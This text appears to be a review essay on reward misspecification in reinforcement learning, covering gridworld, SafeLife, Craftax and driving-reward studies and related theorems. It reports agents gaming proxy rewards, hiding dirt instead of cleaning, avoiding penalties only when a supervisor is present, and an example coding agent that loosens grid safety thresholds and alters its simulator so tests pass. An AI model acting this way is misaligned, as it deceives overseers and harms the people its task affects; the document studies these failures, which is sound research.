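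In another test world, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile, and it loses 30 points for doing so only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The hidden score subtracts the 30 points either way. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Similarly, if a taxi company penalised collisions only on streets with cameras, a taxi that could detect the cameras might learn to avoid collisions only on those streets.

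Even a harm that the reward does cover can happen many times before an agent learns to avoid it. In a third world, a robot that steps into water breaks, and the episode ends. The reward and the hidden score are identical here. Both algorithms found the way to the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. (More recent work, such as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), puts language models into the same grids.)

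### SafeLife

All of these worlds have a fixed layout with one harm in a known place. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built *SafeLife 1.0* to test agents in levels where the harm varies and can spread. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Some patterns are stable, but adding or removing one cell can make them collapse.

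A SafeLife agent walks around the grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. Depending on the level, it earns reward for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells, and then for reaching the exit. The levels also contain green patterns, which never affect the reward. A program generates the levels, so nobody deliberately places the green patterns on the agent's shortest path.

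The board keeps changing by itself, so SafeLife measures damage by comparing the agent's board with a copy in which the agent never acted. It runs the agent's board for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, then compares where the green cells are on average in the two versions. The score is 0 if the agent disturbed nothing and 1 if it destroyed every green cell, and it can exceed 1 if the agent's actions make green cells multiply. In one example, an agent puts a single cell next to a stable green pattern, the pattern dies out within a few steps, and the board's score is 4/7.

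Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. On the 100 test levels for building patterns, the agent completed 48 percent of the task on average and had a side-effect score of 0.35. For clearing patterns, the figures were 76 percent and 0.27. When the only task was to reach the exit past fragile green patterns and chaotic yellow ones, the side-effect score was 0.62. Walking through the yellow patterns does no lasting damage because they repair themselves, but walking through the green ones is easier. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for changing the board, which reduced the damage in some levels and stopped the agent from finishing others.

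Early in training, side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent as the agents learned to concentrate on their task. After that, the agents kept improving at the task, but their side effects did not fall further.

### Does more training help?

In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) trained PPO and deep Q-network (DQN) agents on SafeLife's pattern-building task for 5, 10 and 30 million steps, and compared them with an agent that acts at random. Each agent played 13,000 episodes at 13 levels of difficulty. An agent passed a level if it filled at least half of the blue squares and reached the exit within 1,000 steps.

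| Agent | Levels passed | Share of possible reward | Side-effect score | Share of board explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
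| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

All the trained agents did far less damage than the random one, but how much damage each did had little to do with its skill. The DQN with the least training had the lowest side-effect score, yet it passed fewer levels than random play. It seems to have done little harm mainly because it barely moved around the board. PPO's damage fell between 5 and 10 million steps while its pass rate stayed the same, and it explored less of the board over that period. Another 20 million steps of training raised the pass rate slightly but did not change the damage.

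Individual PPO episodes follow a pattern that the averages don't show. Damage was low when the agent earned almost no reward, peaked when it earned about 40 percent of the available reward, and fell as it earned more. Burden and colleagues suggest that in the middle range the agent only partly knows what to do, and is active enough to break things but not efficient enough to finish quickly.

That explanation is plausible, but the levels could also account for part of the result. The easiest setting uses small boards with few or no green patterns, so a high reward and low damage may both come from an easy level. Either way, the best-trained agent still has a score of 0.24, and it is hard to tell how much of that comes from clumsiness rather than from a reward that leaves out green cells. Separating the two would require knowing what the best possible policy does, and nobody has computed that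 for SafeLife.

### A bad reward or an undertrained agent?

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent has to cross a 5-by-5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, entering either of two pits ends the episode with −10, and any other step gives −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95. Students can edit the rewards, and one exercise asks them to make the pits attractive to the agent.

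The trained agent went into a pit in all ten runs with a pit reward of +5 and in all ten with +20. An observer who only watched the agent couldn't tell which reward was used.

They have different causes. The goal is eight steps away and the nearest pit four, so the discounted returns are

goal: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = 6.38

pit: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × R = 0.857R − 0.285

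where R is the pit reward. The two are equal at R = 7.774. (Without discounting, it would take 9.6.) At +20, the pit is worth 16.86, and an agent that heads for it is doing exactly what the reward asks. At +5, the pit is worth only 4.0, so the agent is leaving 2.38 points on the table. It keeps falling into the pits before it has a chance to find the goal, so the goal's value never spreads back to the start. Jueng at first took this case for reward hacking too, and corrected the reading after computing the best policy.

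The two cases need different repairs. At +5, the agent needs more exploration, and the reward can stay as it is. At +20, the reward has to change, because more exploration would only make the agent choose the pit more consistently. The same check applies to the taxi. Without discounting, its break-even penalty on the 5-by-5 grid is 2, so if the taxi still hits the pedestrian when the penalty is 3, something went wrong in the learning.

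### Hidden dirt, dead cows and a patient taxi

Exploration also matters in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026). A cleaning robot on a 5-by-5 grid can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, one load at a time, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty. Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that hid the dirt got an average sensor reading of 24.0 with no deliveries, and the one that carried it to the bin got 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries. The sensor readings are almost the same, but hiding the dirt takes less work.

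A deep Q-network trained on the sensor reading covered two of the four dirty squares with rugs in its final run and delivered no dirt. The reported reading was 23, one more than two rugs would account for. Osei then trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for every rug and for ending an episode with dirt still in its tank. This agent used no rugs and delivered two loads, though it apparently finished with a third load still in its tank.

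The penalty alone doesn't explain the difference between the two agents, because the second also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level. A penalty can discourage an agent from hiding dirt, but the agent still has to discover the long sequence of moves needed to get the dirt to the bin.

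The largest of the recent experiments uses Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters on maps that differ from game to game. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained PPO agents on the game's own reward for a billion steps each and counted three kinds of conduct that the reward does not penalise:

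- killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food
- cutting more than eight units of wood in an episode
- killing a hostile creature that was more than five squares away, which they count as striking first

The agents killed a harmless creature in 95 percent of episodes and took about five units of wood too many, but they struck first in only about one step in 70,000. This difference fits the taxi example, since breaking the rule on killing was worth about 2.5 points at the margin and an extra unit of wood about 1.1, while attacking from a distance seems to have gained the agents little. Singh and colleagues admit that distance is a crude test of aggression, because a distant archer may already be shooting. When each killing carried a penalty of 10, only about 1 percent of episodes included one, and the average return fell from 37.1 to 31.8.

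The game records only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so Singh and colleagues wrote a detector that counts every death. Average returns can also mislead. Three of their agents, trained by different methods, had similar average returns of between 34.2 and 35.3, but they killed more than one creature in 0.4, 1.3 and 13.8 percent of episodes respectively.

An agent can also commit no violations and still behave in a way its designers didn't want. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* trained taxis that put obeying traffic rules ahead of reward. The rules allowed a taxi to speed in the evening if it had a passenger aboard, because it might be late. In one version of the grid, where time without a passenger carried no penalty, the taxi learned to wait until evening to do its job so that it could drive fast legally. It earned the highest possible reward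 without breaking any rules.

### Does the result follow from the set-up?

A sceptic could say that most of these experiments were bound to come out as they did. The designer leaves a harm out of the reward, makes avoiding it take extra steps, and then reports that a reward-maximising agent causes it. Wu and Lin call their own reward "defective", and Osei deliberately built such a gap into the cleaning world. Leike and colleagues say that the failures of A2C and Rainbow were to be expected, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for dealing with such problems.

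For the box and the rugs, the objection is largely right. Once the returns of the two routes are known, the only open question is whether the algorithm will find the better one. It doesn't always do so easily, or at all. Leike and colleagues needed a good deal of tuning before their agents maximised even the visible reward, and Jueng's agent at +5 missed the best policy every time. But these findings are about learning algorithms, and they add little to the case that omitted harms are a problem.

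The objection has less force against SafeLife and Craftax, whose results could have differed from what their designers expected and are better evidence for that reason. Wainwright and Eckersley chose SafeLife's rules but not the position of each green pattern, and nothing in the set-up determined that side effects would fall early in training and then level off. Singh and colleagues picked three kinds of conduct in Craftax because they expected each to earn reward, but one hardly occurred.

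Small worlds are most useful for testing repairs. Their designers can compute the best policy exactly, count every harm and rerun the same episode with one number changed, none of which is possible on a real road. Leike and colleagues regard their grids as a minimum check, because an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple setting is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because each hidden score is specific to one grid, and an agent tuned to those scores would have learned nothing general about side effects.

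Results from these worlds also can't be used to estimate how often a deployed system would cause unrewarded harm. The 95 percent in Craftax depends on how many cows the game puts near the agent and how much food the agent needs. The experiments count only harms that a researcher had already thought of and written code to detect.

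## Why stronger optimisation can make omitted harms worse

As an agent gets better at its task, the damage it does along the way can go down or up. A better agent makes fewer clumsy moves, which in SafeLife reduced the damage until it levelled off. But a better agent also finds more ways to gain reward by causing damage. Such ways exist only if the harm frees something the agent can use, such as time, space or money.

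### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a simple model. The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing a person values. The person's utility, a single number for how good the world is, rises whenever any attribute rises. The designer gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

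The last part of the model is a resource constraint. A function C measures how much of the available resources a state of the world uses, and only states with C at or below zero are possible. C rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more resources. The robot changes the world in small steps, always within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their first theorem says that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. The proof takes four steps:

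1. Suppose a missing attribute is still above its floor in the final state.
2. Lower it a little. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on this attribute, and C falls, which leaves some resources to spare.
3. Spend them on a small rise in an attribute that the proxy does mention. C is continuous, so a small enough rise keeps the state possible.
4. The proxy is now higher than it was in the supposed final state, so the robot had not finished.

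For the taxi, the shared resources are time and road space, and the missing attribute is the distance it keeps from the pedestrian. On the 5-by-5 grid, the wide detour keeps two squares away and returns 12, the short detour keeps one square away and returns 14, and the straight route keeps no distance at all and returns 16. The taxi can sell each square of distance for 2 points, so the best route keeps none. (The grid moves in whole squares and the model is continuous, but the swap is the same.)

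Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this first result unsurprising and point out that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the minimum distance from pedestrians were a comfortable metre, a taxi that kept only that distance would harm nobody.

### From a trade to a loss

Their main example is a system that ranks posts. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Well-being and diversity are harder to measure than revenue, and the proxy contains only revenue and engagement.

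Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses up the whole 100. If each pair moves together, the optimisation goes like this:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

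Up to the midway point, the proxy and the utility rise together, and an observer who stopped checking there would conclude that the proxy worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why utility then falls using what they call sensitivity, which is how much utility an attribute adds per unit of resource. Here it is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises utility. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1, and every move after that lowers utility. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried each possible pair of attributes as the proxy, utility always ended up below its starting value.

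The loss in the table is small because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Their second theorem deals with lower floors. It requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach this level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under that condition, for any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, full optimisation ends at or below any given level of utility, however low, if the attribute's floor is low enough. The condition is also necessary. Given some technical assumptions, it holds when attributes have diminishing returns, meaning that each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

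(The sum of squares can't itself be used with floors far below zero. A negative attribute has a positive square, so lowering it further would use up resources instead of freeing them.)

The theorem requires that the omitted quantity can fall to a very low value, and the taxi example meets this condition. Driving straight through gains the taxi 2 points but reduces its distance from the pedestrian to zero, killing them.

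Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every missing attribute fixed. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy would then be a real gain, but the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the designer to keep updating the proxy. This works, for small enough steps, if the robot wastes nothing and the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. It fails if the robot may destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, because then the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. In the example, the designers could start with revenue and engagement, but they would have to step in before all four attributes reached 5.

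### Rankings that disagree

That model depends on competition for resources. Skalse and colleagues proved a result for any environment with finitely many states and actions, but it doesn't say how large the damage will be. With J for a policy's expected return, their criterion for a hackable proxy is that the set of available policies contains two, A and B, such that

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

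The taxi's switch from the detour (A) to the straight route (B) fits the definition because it raises the reward from 14 to 16 but lowers the designers' score, which subtracts 100 for the harm, from 14 to −84.

Skalse and colleagues then consider all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. Unless the true reward gives every policy the same value, a proxy is unhackable on this set only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives them all the same value and is therefore useless.

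That is a very strong condition, and the taxi with a collision penalty of 3 fails it even though it behaves well:

| Policy | Reward function, penalty of 3 | Designers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Short detour | 14 | 14 |
| Straight through | 13 | −84 |
| Stay put for 200 steps | −200 | −200 |

Both columns rank the three policies in the same order. A fourth policy, which takes the detour nine times in ten and otherwise stays put, is worth 0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 200 = −7.4 in both columns. The reward function ranks the straight route above this mixture, but the designers rank the straight route below it, so the pair is hackable.

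The value of a mixture of policies is the weighted average of their values, so it can be anywhere between the values of the best and worst policies. If two reward functions differ in the relative size of the gaps between policies, they will therefore rank some pair of mixtures differently. In this example, only a penalty of exactly 100 would remove every disagreement. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies that can remember an initial random choice, and they reach the same conclusion for policies without memory with a longer argument.

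A disagreement like this can matter even though a perfect optimiser would take the detour under either column. The straight route scores only one point below the best under the reward function, so a taxi that has learned its task almost perfectly might hit the pedestrian on every trip. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that looking only at policies close to the proxy's optimum doesn't remove the problem.

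For finite sets of policies, by contrast, a proxy can differ from the true reward in a useful way without being hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this second theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and a proxy can only rank the two policies correctly, rank them the wrong way round or treat them as equal.

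Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts policies that the proxy undervalues, even though training is unlikely to find them. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change along the way. Other researchers apply the definition more narrowly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, proves that a repaired reward is unhackable on a set of two policies, the best one for that reward and a reference policy.

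### Indifferent, not hostile

The main objection is that an agent indifferent to pedestrians does not seek to harm them. When a pedestrian stood at a random spot on one trip in ten, the taxi that always drove straight hit someone on about 1.3 trips in a hundred. A taxi that could see pedestrians and earned reward for hitting them would hit someone on ten trips in a hundred, which is every trip with a pedestrian present.

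Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare a misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest. The people don't intend to harm the animals, and the result, though catastrophic for the animals, is much better than deliberate torture. The paper therefore rejects the worst possible outcome as its standard for catastrophe. By contrast, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) equates catastrophe with the worst case. It models researchers training an agent to share human values before it optimises the world.

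Marklund and colleagues instead use two reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what they get if events unfold without any relation to their preferences, as if the benefits of past human effort had vanished. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. In their grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scored 3.9 would have undone half of the benefit. A robot that breaks one vase would score only slightly below the baseline.

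The objection is right about motives, but the theorems require a trade-off, not hostility. The objection is stronger where there is no trade-off. In the 3-by-3 block, hitting the pedestrian saves no time, so the first theorem's premise fails and a better optimiser is no more dangerous than a worse one.

Improving one good sometimes improves another. A taxi that brakes gently saves fuel and is more comfortable for its passenger, so rewarding only fuel savings could also improve comfort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes such cases because every attribute in it uses up resources.

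Real tasks can involve a trade-off between reward and safety in some situations but not in others. In driving, many safety margins take time, such as a longer gap to the car in front, a lower speed near a school or a stop at a crossing. On an empty road, though, there are no pedestrians or other drivers to endanger by going faster. The Craftax agents also showed a mixture, since killing cows increased their reward and striking first hardly did. How common these trade-offs are probably varies more within a task than between tasks, so a few typical trips are a poor test of a system.

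### Larger networks and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of whether more capable agents do worse on the intended objective. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulators and trained agents on them, using neural networks that varied in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

In the best-known case, cars join a motorway from a slip road. A learning algorithm controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The intended objective is a short average commute, but the algorithm is rewarded for a proxy, high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Motorway traffic then flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped cars were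 stuck.

The change was abrupt. Past a certain network size, the proxy score jumped and the true score collapsed. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, and they warn that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller networks. Their results for all nine proxies were:

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true score fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
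| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Covid policy | gives health too little weight | no | no |
| Covid policy | ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| River Raid (video game) | gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| River Raid | adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
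| Insulin dosing | uses health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

The true score fell for five of the nine proxies. These were one of the four that only got a weight wrong and four of the five that changed or restricted what the reward measured. This fits the idea that leaving something out of the reward is worse than giving it too little weight, although nine cases are too few to establish it.

The five cases aren't evidence of how common the problem is, because Pan and colleagues designed every proxy to be wrong. The insulin case is also debatable. The larger networks reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin, which lowered the true score only because the researchers took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. River Raid with too little weight on smooth movement was counted as harmless, but longer training eventually lowered the true score there too.

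Factors other than network size also mattered. In the traffic simulator, cars with finer control over their acceleration had about the same proxy score but a lower true score. In the Covid simulator, more testing gave the agent a clearer view of infections, which had a similar, slight effect.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one. Each of their detectors scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks, using a measure on which random guessing scores 50 percent.

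### When the proxy usually agrees with the goal

Pan and colleagues found hacking even when the proxy was clearly positively correlated with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a new definition of hacking on this finding. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward (r > 0) over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

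They then prove a limit on the damage. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. The less it departs, the tighter the limit. This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for departing, and the formula gives the size of the penalty: the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 − r²) times √χ².

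In the traffic simulator, the true score is minus the total commute time. The base policy scored −2,280, and training on average speed alone lowered this to −57,380, about 25 times worse. With the penalty, the score was −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. The penalty result is for the best strength the researchers tried, judged by the true score, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

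The limit applies only to policies that stick to actions the base policy sometimes takes, so it can fail to protect the pedestrian. Suppose the base policy copies careful drivers who always take one of the two detours. The proxy and the designers' score are identical on those routes, so r is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. If the taxi then drives straight through, the theorem doesn't apply, because no driver in the data ever did that.

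Now suppose that one human trip in a thousand goes straight through, and treat each trip as a single choice of route:

| Route | Share of human trips | Reward function | Designers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | 50% | 14 | 14 |
| Wide detour | 49.9% | 12 | 12 |
| Straight through | 0.1% | 16 | −84 |

The rare collisions lower the correlation to about 0.22, and the penalty is now large enough to stop the taxi from always driving straight. The best policy under this penalty drops the wide detour entirely and hits the pedestrian on about four trips in a thousand. The designers' average score rises from 12.9 to 13.6, so by the definition no hacking has occurred, but the taxi hits four times as many people as the human drivers did. The guarantee applies to the total score, so it allows more collisions in exchange for saved time.

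Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) improve the limit in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the example above, the older formula limits the loss of a taxi that always drives straight to about 411 points compared with the human drivers. The newer formula limits it to 97, which is the taxi's actual loss. Across five test environments, their agents also had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' agents.

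Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case reward can still be arbitrarily bad for actions the base policy never takes, because no data restrict it. For example, a correlation measured on careful drivers can't be used to estimate how bad a collision would be.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how precise an objective must be to be safe if small errors can do this much harm. It considers a highly capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. In its example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the grid is at risk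 of a large blackout.

Here the paper defines a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two other reference points. The upper one is the best result a policy can achieve with no information about the world or about what people want. The lower one is the average result when a capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences.

Random behaviour is safe in this model because causing a catastrophe takes skill. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. A coding agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, and bringing down the power grid would be much harder.

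Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information that the designer has to put into the objective to keep the agent above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as good outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. The other is 1 divided by the highest chance, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If each outcome is unlikely to be achievable, the designer has to supply a long list of acceptable alternatives. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which no designer could provide.

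The formula doesn't always give such large numbers. Suppose rewards run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the lower reference point, including an allowance for its spread, is 0.01. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. The first factor grows only with the logarithm of how rare good outcomes are, so for it to reach a terabyte, the lower reference point would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. This is possible if an outcome is a complete record of future data and nearly all conceivable records are gibberish, but the designer may not have to rule out gibberish bit by bit.

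The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, which is the assumption a critic would question first. Under it, a taxi that learned not to hit a pedestrian at column 3 would have learned nothing about hitting one at column 4. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information would still be enormous if similar outcomes are achievable in the same circumstances. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

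The safety of random behaviour also depends on the setting. A coding agent that acts at random is plausibly safe if its changes need approval, but a car that steers at random on a busy street is not. In SafeLife, the random agent did more damage than any trained one. The lower reference point is also hard to pin down. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues call this kind of definition problematic because it relies on what an agent with an unrelated goal would be likely to achieve, which isn't obvious in most environments.

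A further result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. Some combination of proxy and limit on optimisation does better than an uninformed policy, however little information the designer can supply, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The limit keeps the agent close to a starting policy, as the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues does, but it also caps how useful the agent can be.

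The theorems assume that the designer sets the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then maximises it perfectly. But designers can often correct an objective after seeing what the agent does. Many deployed systems also stop learning before release, so they no longer explicitly maximise anything. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when these systems are safe.

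## When a collision is priced too cheaply

Putting a harm into the reward function doesn't prevent it if the penalty is too small. Published rewards for self-driving cars illustrate this, because most of them penalise collisions. Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, the newest from 2020. They took every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning conferences and journals, and added some from specialist driving venues. They then chose ten arbitrarily and worked out each reward in full, mostly by writing to the designers. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

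### A crash or a parked car

One of their tests compares two trips. On the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. On the second, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, so a reward function that gives the first a higher return is flawed.

Nine of the ten rewards allow the comparison. (In the tenth paper's simulator, cars can't collide.) Seven of the nine give the crash the higher return. One of the seven is for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. Without it, the count is six out of eight. These are their estimates, without discounting:

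| Task | What the reward mainly depends on | Parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | distance covered | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City streets | speed | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| City streets | matching a target speed | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| City streets | target speed, distance from other cars, arrival | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Roundabout | speed | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | speed and overtaking | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
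| Racing game | speed | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
| Road junction | getting across | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians | time taken | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper's appendix prints −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and its final result depends on that figure.)

In the first row, the car earns one point per metre. A collision that wrecks it completely subtracts 0.00002 points, and leaving its lane subtracts 2, so about two metres of driving make up for both penalties.

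The reward in the second row gives one point per km/h of speed, ten times a second, or 600 points a second at 60 km/h. Hitting a pedestrian subtracts 100 points, which the car makes up in a sixth of a second at that speed. A full second in the oncoming lane subtracts 1,000, ten times as much as hitting the pedestrian. In both cases the reward grows with the length of the trip while the penalty for a crash stays fixed, so a crash takes away a smaller share of the total on a longer trip.

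### How often the car may crash

The last two rewards in the table pass this test, but they are still very lenient. To measure how lenient, Knox and colleagues add a third trip, on which the car arrives safely, and ask how reliable a driver has to be before driving scores better than staying parked. Let p be the probability of arriving, and suppose that every other trip ends in the crash. Driving and parking are equally good when

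parked = p × arrives + (1 − p) × crashes

which gives

p = (parked − crashes) / (arrives − crashes)

At the indifference point, a taxi expects the same reward from driving as from staying parked. Suppose it gets 0 for staying parked, 16 for a successful trip and −20 for a trip with a crash. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, the indifference point is p = 20/36 ≈ 0.556, so a taxi that crashes on about 44 percent of its trips scores as well, on average, as one that never moves.

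The break-even penalty on the 5-by-5 grid was only 2, but that taxi could always avoid the collision. The penalty has to be far larger for a taxi that sometimes crashes by accident. For parking to score better than driving whenever the taxi crashes more than once in N trips, a crash has to return −16 × (N − 1), which is about −160,000 when N is 10,000.

To compare the rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

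km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip in km

The fraction is the number of safe trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. The junction reward's indifference point is a crash on about 17 percent of trips, or one every 0.11 km. The crowd reward's is a crash on about 4 percent of trips, or one every 1.02 km. The trips are about 20 and 40 metres long, respectively. Under the other seven rewards, a car that crashed on every trip would still score higher than a parked one.

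The human benchmark is the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Even under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers scores as well by driving as by staying parked. The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume several trip lengths and police reports leave out many minor collisions, but such errors are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

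### What a pedestrian costs in minutes

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *LeTS-Drive*, designed the crowd reward for a simulated car that plans its way among many moving pedestrians. The car loses 0.1 points per step of a tenth of a second, or one point per second. If it hits a pedestrian at a speed of v metres per second, it loses

1,000 × (v² + 0.5)

Cai and colleagues call this "a large penalty". At 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace, it is 1,500 points, the same as for 1,500 seconds of driving, so hitting someone at that speed lowers the return as much as arriving 25 minutes late.

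The penalty rises steeply with speed. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) it is 100,500 points, or about 28 hours. A trip takes about half a minute, so driving into someone deliberately would not improve the car's score, but taking risks can. At walking pace, where the penalty is 1,500 points, a manoeuvre that saves 30 seconds breaks even at a 2 percent chance of hitting a pedestrian, since 30 / 1,500 = 0.02.

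Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, and cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of 11.6 million dollars for a statistical life. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars (a figure assumed here), a death is equivalent to 580,000 hours of delay. Even if only one in twenty collisions at 36 km/h were fatal, the deaths alone would make each collision equivalent to 29,000 hours, about a thousand times the 28 hours in LeTS-Drive.

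### When a crash cuts the losses

In most of these tasks, a crash ends the episode. When every step carries a penalty, an agent can therefore lose less reward by crashing than by continuing, as in the four-state world of Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

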